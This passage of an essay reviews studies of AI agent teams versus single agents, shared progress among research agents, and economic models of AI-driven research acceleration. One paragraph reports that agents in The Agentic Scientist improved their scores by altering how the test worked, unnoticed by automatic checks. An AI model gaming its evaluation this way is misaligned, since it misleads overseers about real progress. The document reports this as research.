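The fitted model explains little of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents does nearly as well (0.360), so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing to the predictions of success rates. The full model is better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of new cases, compared with 54% for a rule based on the AI model's ability alone.

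The budgets may also have been less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report that every arrangement had the same total number of reasoning tokens, but also that single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and centralised teams 21.5. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the teams would have had to use about three times as many tokens. If they did, the comparison favoured the teams, and extra computation may explain some of the gain in financial analysis.

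The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. A single agent using a later model would probably do better on these tasks, which should leave less for a team to add. But people give better models harder jobs, so the share of real work that benefits from a team may not fall.

### One agent with the whole budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran a narrower comparison with a stricter limit on thinking. They tested one agent against five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in a row, such as where the composer of a certain country's anthem was born. They used four models and six limits on thinking tokens, and each team had to share the same number of tokens that the single agent had to itself.

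| Limit in thinking tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams were clearly ahead only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning. Part of that lead may come from how Google's Gemini models handle token limits, since a team called the model several times and produced more visible thinking under the same limit. At 1,000 tokens, a team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents used about twice as many thinking tokens as a single agent but answered fewer questions correctly.

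Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception to the averages. On the harder set of questions, its debating teams scored a few points higher than an ordinary single agent at every token limit from 500 up. Tran and Kiela treat this difference as within the margin of error, and asking the single agent to think for longer closed part of the gap.

They give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. By the data processing inequality, a result from information theory,

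I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue but can't add one that wasn't in the original. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore always do at least as well as one that sees only M.

Real models don't make perfect use of what they read, and the inequality ignores the effort of working out an answer. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, but most players would still benefit from a colleague's analysis. So the theory explains what teams lose, but experiments are needed to find out whether they gain more than they lose.

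In one such experiment, Tran and Kiela made the material harder to read by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. The single agent was ahead with 30% replaced, but with 70% replaced, a team whose members worked one after another was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Breaking the work into steps seems to help when misleading text would otherwise disrupt a single line of reasoning.

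The single agent and the team also failed on partly different questions. Out of 1,175 questions, one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent got 389 right and the team got 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have raised the score from 33% to 39%, but this would have required running both. The single agent tended to consider too few possibilities and the team to drift from the question.

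This study and the financial tasks don't really conflict, because Tran and Kiela's agents only had to think about a question, whereas the financial analysts had to search for information in several places. Splitting the work among agents can help with searching even if it doesn't help with thinking.

### Thirty agents that are worth two

If several agents answer the same question, they may mostly repeat one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is really worth. The effect takes its name from Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported more than a century ago that people each contribute less as their group grows. For a team of N agents, the effective size is

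N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), with ρ = cN^(−β)

Here ρ measures how much the agents' answers agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The number c sets the general level of agreement, and β determines how fast agreement falls as the team grows. If β is zero, agreement never falls, and a team of any size is worth at most 1/c agents. If β is between zero and one, a larger team is always worth more, but each new agent adds less than the last.

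Take 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, working on difficult arithmetic problems. When the copies debated their answers, c was 0.57 and β was 0.014:

ρ = 0.57 × 30^(−0.014) ≈ 0.54

N_eff = 30/(1 + 29 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

When each copy reread its own earlier answer instead, c was 0.34 and β was 0.252, which makes ρ about 0.14 and the team's effective size about 5.8 agents. Doubling the team from 30 copies to 60 would raise its effective size from about 5.8 to 7.4 without debate, but only from 1.79 to 1.83 with debate, if the formula still holds at that size. With parameters fitted to teams of up to five copies of this model, the formula predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%, so it seems quite reliable within the range tested.

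The team with an effective size of six wasn't much more accurate than the team with an effective size of two. Accuracy rose from about 10% for one agent to about 26% with debate and 28% with rereading, so much of the extra variety must have been in the wrong answers. The measure also counts agreement on the right answer as repetition, so a low effective size doesn't always mean a team has failed. Another model solved 87.2% of a different set of problems alone, and its five-agent teams had an effective size of only 1.02.

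In a third version, the agents saw answers to unrelated problems, and the team's effective size was about the same as when they reread their own answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that agents in a debate gain from looking at the problem again, and gain little from what the other agents wrote. Debate also used far more compute, because every agent had to read the others' answers.

Mixing models from three families made debating teams less repetitive. On the arithmetic problems, it raised their ceiling from about 1.8 agents to 2.9. This supports the earlier worry that identical copies share blind spots, but 2.9 is still well below the result for 30 copies of one model that only reread their own answers, which were worth about six agents. The formula doesn't apply to every kind of team. These agents all answered the same question, so any agreement was repetition. When each agent does a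 different part of a job, they may agree on very little or have no common answer to compare.

### Finishing sooner

A firm might accept some waste in order to finish earlier. The project in the section on dividing work included 200 hours of steps that no number of copies could shorten. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on s machines, the work gets done faster by a factor of

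1/((1 − p) + p/s)

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same law applies to AI agents. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs and varied how many of the jobs had to wait for other jobs to finish. Under this law, five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if 20% can.

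The teams broadly followed this pattern, gaining most when the jobs were independent and almost nothing when most depended on one another. On the independent jobs, teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit, while those using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it. All of these agents received their jobs in advance, so they spent no time deciding who should do what. When agents chose their own jobs, they ran into problems familiar from large computer networks, including conflicting changes, extra messages and delays caused by slow members.

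Communication can grow much faster than the team. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns, or rounds of thinking and responding, rises with team size n as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, though the figure for ten is uncertain because it is extrapolated from teams of up to four. With a fixed budget, more turns mean less reasoning in each. Kim and colleagues expect this to become a serious problem beyond three or four agents, but in a separate test, teams using the fairly weak Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

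Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by counting tokens. They had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. They call around eight agents the optimum because tokens per agent were lowest at that size, but the total kept rising as teams grew. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 50,000 each, the team of eight uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. Eight is therefore a good team size only if the larger team builds the application faster or better, which token counts don't measure.

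Wu, Liang and Hu also organised agents like the surgical team that Brooks recommended for programmers. This design was competitive with others on quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer to finish.

### A debate inside one model

A single agent can get some of the benefits of a debate on its own. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the text that models write while they think. (This is not the Kim who led the comparison of teams.) Evans and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote this study, relied on it for their claim that models carry on an internal debate.

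The researchers gave 8,262 problems to several models, including DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, and DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but didn't get that training. Another AI model judged whether each piece of reasoning contained features of a conversation. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21.3 points more likely to switch to another point of view. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 didn't reconsider its approach to the same problem and got it wrong.

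These figures show only that such exchanges are more common in models trained to reason. The training experiments are better evidence that the exchanges help. Small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves more often. Models that had first been trained on reasoning written as dialogue also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. In another experiment, strengthening a feature inside a model linked to expressing surprise in conversation raised the model's accuracy.

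By the definition used so far, one running model is an individual, however it thinks. But people often rely on one another to object to plans and settle disagreements, and here a single model does both. A developer can also choose whether an objection comes from the same model in the same text or from a second copy that sees only part of it. An agent that clears its working text halfway through a task and continues from its notes is similar to one copy handing the task to another. For AI, the line between individual and collective capability therefore depends partly on how a developer divides up the text.

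This doesn't prove that a model contains several minds. A chess player who thinks "but then she takes my rook" is still one person imagining an opponent. Models also learned from human writing, where careful thought often takes the form of questions and objections, so the conversational style may simply be a good way to write down checks on their reasoning. The voices all come from the same weights and may share blind spots.

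The findings may even count against using several separate agents, because a model that already raises and answers its own objections gains less from a second agent that does the same. That would help explain why single agents did so well in Tran and Kiela's tests.

### Training agents to work together

In most of these comparisons, researchers organised the teams with written instructions. Epoch AI expects developers to replace such instructions with training, as they did with prompts telling models to think step by step. The instructions for Anthropic's research tool, for example, fixed the agents' roles and how many agents to start. A model trained for teamwork could decide how many helpers a job needs, how to divide the work and what to do when two agents try to change the same file.

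Epoch AI also argues that equal computation can be too strict a test, because a single agent may be unable to use 3.75 times as many tokens well. Models get confused by very long texts. Tran and Kiela's single agent gained less than one percentage point when its limit rose from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. If a firm can afford more computation than one agent can use, a team may be the best way to use the rest, even if it gets less out of each token. But Tran and Kiela's teams levelled off at about the same score, so adding agents helps only where they can do something new. Epoch AI believes that most economically important work can be divided well enough, though it calls the exact share an open problem.

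Epoch AI thought laboratories might announce models trained for teamwork within a year or two. About five months later, in January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which it trained to create helper agents and give them parts of a job to do in parallel.

Training agents to work together could change the results of the earlier comparisons. In Becker and Murphy's terms, agents that learned to send shorter, more useful messages would lower coordination costs, making larger teams worthwhile. But training can also make a single agent better at searching widely and checking its own work. Finding out which effect matters more would require giving a single agent and a team the same amount of training, then the same budget for the job.

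## What AI agents doing research gain from sharing results

A laboratory that runs a hundred copies of a model on one problem to get an answer sooner has to decide whether the copies should see one another's results. Researchers can measure the effect of sharing by running the same number of copies of the same model on the same task, with and without it. Nobody can make this comparison so cleanly with people, because the same scientist can't join two research groups with a fresh memory each time.

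### Five agents that match thirty-three

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let several copies of one model work on a problem in a shared workspace, with no leader and no assigned roles. They told each agent to start with a different approach, log its results and failures where the others could read them, and normally switch to another agent's approach only if it had clearly scored better. For comparison, they had the same number of copies work in isolation and counted only the best result. Each agent had the same budget of actions or time in both versions.

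One task was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so agents have to work out the rules and goal by playing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could use up to five times as many actions on each level as a human player needed. Isolated agents tried each of 25 games 64 times, and teams of three and five tried each game 20 times. The table shows how often at least one agent finished the whole game.

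| Number of agents | Isolated | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 13 | 4.7% | not tested |
| 33 | 8.1% | not tested |

Three communicating agents therefore did about as well as 13 isolated ones, and five did about as well as 33. The teams clearly did better, but the figure of 33 depends on a few lucky runs. Isolated agents finished only three of the 25 games, and the published rates imply that they finished each of two games only once in 64 attempts. A random selection of k attempts includes that one success with a probability of k/64, so it takes many isolated agents to make success likely. If they had finished each of those two games twice, 21 agents would have been enough to match the team of five, while no number would have been enough if they had never finished either.

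The gains were also concentrated. Teams of five finished only four games, including LP85, where they succeeded in 65% of attempts and isolated agents failed all 64 of theirs. On average, the teams got further than the best of five isolated agents in 18 games and less far in seven, by at most 0.85 of a level. The average member of a five-agent team also scored 8.9% on the benchmark's official measure, which rewards finishing levels in few actions, compared with 3.8% for the average isolated agent.

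Teams of communicating agents wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents. Below about 400,000 tokens per agent, the isolated agents were ahead. The 33 isolated agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five, so the team's advantage is smaller when measured in tokens than in number of agents.

### Passing on half-finished work

In another of Park and colleagues' tasks, agents wrote a program to pack up to 10,000 irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 test cases. Each run lasted three hours. The best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945, and the best of 60 isolated agents scored 0.883 with the same total working time. The previous record was 0.894.

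In the best team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent read the description in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. This version was fast enough to compare every orientation of a piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then added a bonus for touching the walls. The best isolated agent also tried the first agent's idea but gained much less from it.

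Park and colleagues call this *verified progress sharing*. One agent makes some progress, a score confirms it, and the others continue from there. They describe the benefit with a simple model in which a task has m steps and agent i needs a time X_ij for step j. The best isolated agent and the team finish after

T(isolated) = minᵢ (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

T(team) = minᵢ X_i1 + minᵢ X_i2 + … + minᵢ X_im

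Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first step of a problem and nine for the second, while another needs eight and two. Each would take ten hours alone. If the first agent shares its result after one hour, the other can finish the second step in two more, so together they take three hours.

The advantage of sharing results grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking one agent an hour on average with exponentially distributed times, and five agents each have five hours. The chance that at least one finishes is about 15% if they work in isolation, but they are almost certain to finish if they share results. If the five agents think so alike that they amount to two independent searchers, the chance of finishing with sharing falls to about 54%. The model also assumes that an agent can take over another's result without extra time or effort and that the score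 always identifies real progress, so it shows the most that sharing could achieve.

Agents that share results can still make use of a design that has fallen behind the team's best. In a four-day task, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol looked for the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. When the team's best program was 1,970 bytes, one agent had a version of 1,993 bytes. It combined its design with part of another agent's to reach 1,959 bytes, and the other agent then reordered some of the numbers to reach 1,957. The best of four agents working in isolation ended at 3,160 bytes.

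That comparison rests on a single team run. The program also beat a human design of 2,461 bytes, but Park and colleagues had made that design themselves by compressing an open-source model, so people competing for the smallest size might do better.

### When agents can't tell what counts as progress

In the model, a team has no advantage on a one-step task because it has no partial progress to pass on. Much the same happens when agents can't check their partial progress. Park and colleagues tested this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official grader runs only after the agents have stopped. Agents can run their own tests on some tasks, but these tests can miss important requirements. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks and a team of two on 60.7%. When two agents worked in isolation, at least one succeeded on 62.4%.

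The isolated pair had an advantage because the grader picked out the correct answer. A real user who received two different solutions would have to work out which to trust. The pair and the team also differed by only about one and a half tasks, so the result mainly shows that sharing brought no measurable gain.

Agents may also fail to use their combined knowledge. Park and colleagues cite a study by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of agents diluted expert judgments by compromising with non-experts. They also cite an Anthropic report of agents that conformed to one another or kept decisive evidence to themselves. Anthropic's coordinating agents did find more software vulnerabilities than isolated ones, but they used more tokens and searched more widely. Within the same search area, both groups used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

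A faulty score could do more damage than a missing one, because a group that copies whatever scores best could spread a false improvement to all its members. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, had agents improve a program that trains a small language model to solve maths problems. In some runs, an agent raised its score by changing how the test worked, such as by letting the model answer several times and take a majority vote. The automatic checks missed this, and the researchers found it only when they inspected the programs afterwards.

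### Sooner, but not always further

Lange and colleagues also tested the effect of sharing on this task. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.7 either exchanged their conclusions after each round of research or worked separately, with three runs of each version. With sharing, the agents improved faster and the weaker one stayed closer to the stronger one. The best final scores were only slightly higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

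Three runs are too few to rule out a worthwhile difference. But there is also reason to expect a small difference on this task, because most of the gains came from combining published training methods. The model had probably learned many of these methods in its own training, and agents could look up the rest on the web. If each agent has access to all the useful ideas, isolated agents should eventually find them too, and sharing mainly saves time.

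Working separately was a greater disadvantage in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026). The system's nine agents, also running Sonnet 4.6, propose experiments, criticise one another's plans and keep a shared record of successes and dead ends. Gao and colleagues compared the full system with two other versions, one in which agents could see the record but not comment on each other's work, and one in which they worked alone.

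| Task and measure | Isolated agents | Record but no comments | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug side effect on the heart (AUROC) | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

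The full system did best on every task, but isolated agents beat the version without comments on two of the four. A shared record may do harm if nobody questions what goes into it, as when Zhuang's models shared unchecked solutions. Most of the results on the four tasks come from single runs, so chance could explain some of the differences. The language-model result is more reliable, because three runs of the full system ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, all well ahead of the isolated agents.

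Adding more agents to a group that shares results did not reliably help either. On a task about how mutations affect the coronavirus's ability to bind to human cells, the correlation between predictions and measurements fell from 0.874 with two agents to about 0.67 with nine and 0.506 with fourteen. Lange and colleagues found that two agents matched a single agent's best score in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. They suspect that agents in larger groups converge on similar small improvements, duplicating effort even when they can read each other's notes.

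### A record that stays open

The log in these experiments serves one team for one run. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lasting version, EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's AI agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a ranked list of solutions that any agent can download, and a discussion board. The site opened in March 2026, and by May its agents had set new records on 11 of 15 problems, by Bianchi and colleagues' count.

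The best-documented record concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but is unknown in eleven. The best known arrangement in eleven dimensions had 582 balls for about 40 years, then 592, then 593. On EinsteinArena, an agent called alpha_omega_agents found a promising arrangement of 594 balls that still overlapped slightly. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement and reformulated the problem to shrink the overlaps to almost nothing. It then found that certain products of the balls' coordinates were nearly whole numbers, and making them exact gave a valid solution. Bianchi and colleagues later used agents to extend the method and reached 604.

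KawaiiCorgi's use of another agent's arrangement is good evidence that the shared record helped. But a history like this can't show how far the same agents would have got alone, and it is hard to know how much people helped because the site doesn't require agents' operators to identify themselves. The records also vary a lot in importance. One raised the total size of 21 circles packed into a rectangle from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. On a problem about prime numbers, Bianchi and colleagues compare the record with an AI system's score, although they say people already had much better solutions than AI did.

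### Two different baselines

Tran and Kiela found that single agents answered questions about as well as teams. This doesn't necessarily contradict Park and colleagues' results, because the two studies mostly compare teams with different things. Tran and Kiela gave one agent the whole budget, while Park and colleagues usually split it among isolated copies. One agent with the whole budget can build on everything it has found so far, as long as it remembers it. Isolated copies can't build on one another's findings, and several may pursue the same dead end. A team can beat isolated copies just by avoiding that waste, but to beat one agent with the whole budget it needs some further advantage, such as a wider range of ideas.

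Some tests include all three arrangements, with the same total budget of actions or experiments in each row.

| Task | Isolated copies | One agent with the whole budget | Team that shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the game SB26 | about 8% | 0% | 15% |
| Finishing the game LP85 | 0% | at most 10% | 65% |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9790 | 0.9777 |

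In the last row, giving the whole budget to one agent closes about three-quarters of the gap between isolated copies and the team. The remaining difference is within the range of the full system's repeat runs. So on this task, most of the benefit of sharing came from undoing the harm of splitting the budget.

The team pulled ahead later. Gao and colleagues restarted both from the team's best program and allowed about a hundred more experiments. The team lowered the error to 0.9730, while the single agent found no improvement. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never tried the change that first helped the team. In another test on the coronavirus task, this time starting from an existing method, three team runs averaged a correlation of 0.838 and three single-agent runs averaged 0.809. However, Gao and colleagues gave both the same number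 of experiments but not the same number of tokens, so the team could think more about each experiment.

Teams have a much larger advantage in the two games, but Park and colleagues chose those games because teams had already done well at them. On the packing task, isolated Sonnet agents that could work for up to 72 hours reached 0.891 at best, well below the best three-hour team, so extra time alone didn't get them unstuck.

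Small budgets reverse the result. When five agents had to share the budget normally given to one, none got past the first level of LP85, and a single agent did better. Tran and Kiela's agents also had small budgets, and they had no score to check partial answers against. One agent is probably better for a short question, and a team is probably better for a long search in which each step can be scored.

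### A better model or more sharing

The long packing runs also vary both the model and whether agents share results. For each model, the table gives the best score from 12 isolated runs and the best from two runs of four-agent teams.

| Model | Isolated | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 |

On this task, sharing results raised the score much more than switching from Sonnet to the stronger Opus. The switch added 0.002 for isolated agents, while letting Sonnet agents share results added 0.019. Opus gained even more from sharing, 0.029, possibly because better agents find more that is worth passing on. But two team runs per model are far too few to establish that better agents gain more from sharing. The best three-hour Sonnet team outscored both long-running teams, so differences between runs can be larger than the difference between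 the models.

A large improvement in model ability can help much more than sharing results. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent finished ARC-AGI-3 games less than 1% of the time, and working in a team of five raised this to 8%. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the same benchmark.

A proper test of whether individual capability or coordination and accumulated knowledge is the main limit would take several models of clearly different strength and run each as isolated copies, as one agent with the whole budget, and as a team. Each setup would need many runs and the same total number of tokens and experiments. The test should also include problems whose results take weeks to check, because the clearest gains from sharing so far come from tasks where a computer could score every attempt.

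## How growth models combine the two limits

The experiments in the last section lasted hours or days. Forecasts of AI progress cover years and whole research fields, so economists compress the same questions into a few numbers in an equation. Most start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. (Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) With A for the level of knowledge and L for the number of researchers, the amount of new knowledge added at each moment is

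dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. In work on AI, A usually means *algorithmic efficiency*. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computation to train an equally capable model.

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers repeat one another's work or lose time to coordination. A hundred times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and about 32 times as fast at λ = 0.75.

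The exponent φ measures how past knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help by supplying useful tools, and negative if that help is outweighed because the easy discoveries have already been made. At φ = 0.5, a field with four times as much knowledge adds twice as much each year with the same staff, so its percentage growth is half what it was. The falling research productivity behind Moore's law is therefore consistent with any φ below 1. Kremer's equation for population and technology is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1.

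When AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so L rises in proportion to A. The pace then depends on A^(λ + φ). If λ + φ is 1.1, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the sum is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer. With φ at 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the sum from 0.9 to 1.1, so a modest difference in how well copies coordinate could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Genewein and colleagues call sustained acceleration a strong assumption, because in finite systems something usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite.

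Steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If A and research effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1, which fits λ = 1 with φ = 0 but also λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.5. A sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress 100 times faster in the first case, but only 10 times faster in the second.

### Better researchers or more of them

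The simplest way to include individual ability is to multiply L by a quality factor q, which gives (qL)^λ. Making researchers ten times as good then has the same effect as having ten times as many, and at λ = 0.5 either change makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. This makes sense if the diminishing returns come from a limited supply of good ideas within reach, because a researcher who is twice as good would use up those ideas about as fast as two researchers.

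If the losses come from meetings and misunderstandings, researcher quality q belongs outside the exponent on the number of researchers L, as in qL^λ. Ten times the quality then gives ten times the pace, because raising quality doesn't add people who need to talk to one another. By the test for the binding limit, one per cent more quality speeds up progress by one per cent, while one per cent more researchers speeds it up by only about half a per cent at λ = 0.5.

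*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to weight quality and numbers differently. It measures AI research labour as K × Q^γ, where K is the computation used to run AI researchers and Q is how capable each one is. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. If Q is the exponential of that score, existing estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. One extra point is then equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies, and 16 extra points are equivalent to running about 11 to 120 times as many.

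Those estimates draw on a 2023 study of how far extra computation when running a model can replace extra training. They come from older models and combine two studies of different tasks. They also don't apply to problems that the weaker model never solves, because no number of copies would be enough.

### When one input stays fixed

AI research also needs computation for experiments. A common way to model this replaces L in the first equation with a combined research effort Y:

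Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is now the computation available for experiments, L is thinking work by people or AI systems, and α is the weight of computation. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 if the inputs are good substitutes and below 1 if each is of little use without the other. The table shows Y as L increases, with α at 0.5 and C fixed at 1.

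| Thinking work L | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.25 (σ = 0.8) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

At ρ = −1, ten times as much thinking takes research most of the way to its ceiling, and a thousand times as much adds little more. At ρ = −0.25, the ceiling is eight times higher, even though σ is only 0.8 instead of 0.5. Small errors in measuring σ can therefore change a forecast a great deal. Losses from working in parallel reduce the possible speedup further. If Y can rise at most 16-fold and λ is 0.5, research can speed up at most fourfold.

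Adding copies of an AI never raises the ceiling, but making each copy more capable might. A better researcher may learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a weaker one does from ten, which has the same effect as more computation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes another way, for a case where human labour is the scarce input. In its model, better technology yields more AI research work per unit of computation and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters much more near the ceiling. In the formula above with ρ = −1, cutting the weight of the scarce input from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10, even if people don't move to the remaining tasks. But the paper leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so it shows when AI can replace human thinking, but not whether those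 shortages would then limit progress.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, firms should respond by using much more computation per employee.

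In the main version of the estimate, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation was associated with 2.58% more research computation per employee. That gives σ = 2.58, which means thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computation. Rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware is then possible if λ + φ is above 1.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, which become more expensive as models grow. This version therefore uses the number of such experiments a firm can afford, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. When σ is below 1, rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible,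 because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much computation on experiments as on final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but it probably changed. The assumption is especially a problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Training computation also appears on both sides of the second version's regression, which helps explain why it fits almost perfectly (R² of 0.98).

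The first result isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49. When they calculated the price of computation differently, it fell to 0.89, just below 1, though the difference from 1 is within the margin of error. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 changes the condition for an explosion. The change may matter less in practice than it seems, because at σ = 0.89 and α = 0.5, research effort could still grow about 300-fold before it reached the ceiling.

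The second version also assumes that AI systems are no better than people at predicting from small experiments how a large model will behave. If a firm can learn what it needs from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. An AI system that made these predictions better than people do would therefore ease the shortage of experiments through individual capability.

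### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole US economy. They treat production as a set of tasks with σ below 1, so the tasks done worst, which they call *weak links*, limit how much the others add to output. If software makes up 2% of an economy and ρ = −1, unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2%, because everything else would still take as much work as before.

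They find that on individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that rate, a machine that starts half as productive as a worker catches up in about 23 years. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

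The paper is preliminary. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave 5 points instead of 3, on a slightly different measure. The results also depend on what Jones and Tonetti call their one key assumption, that the tasks people automate next are on average those with the highest labour costs.

Growth models' forecasts vary widely with how fast machines improve and take over tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a forecast in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) reports that figure but argues for at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

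Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that in research, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth in total output will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. An AI system could therefore be far better than any expert at most tasks for years while the economy grew at nearly its old rate.

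### Several loops at once

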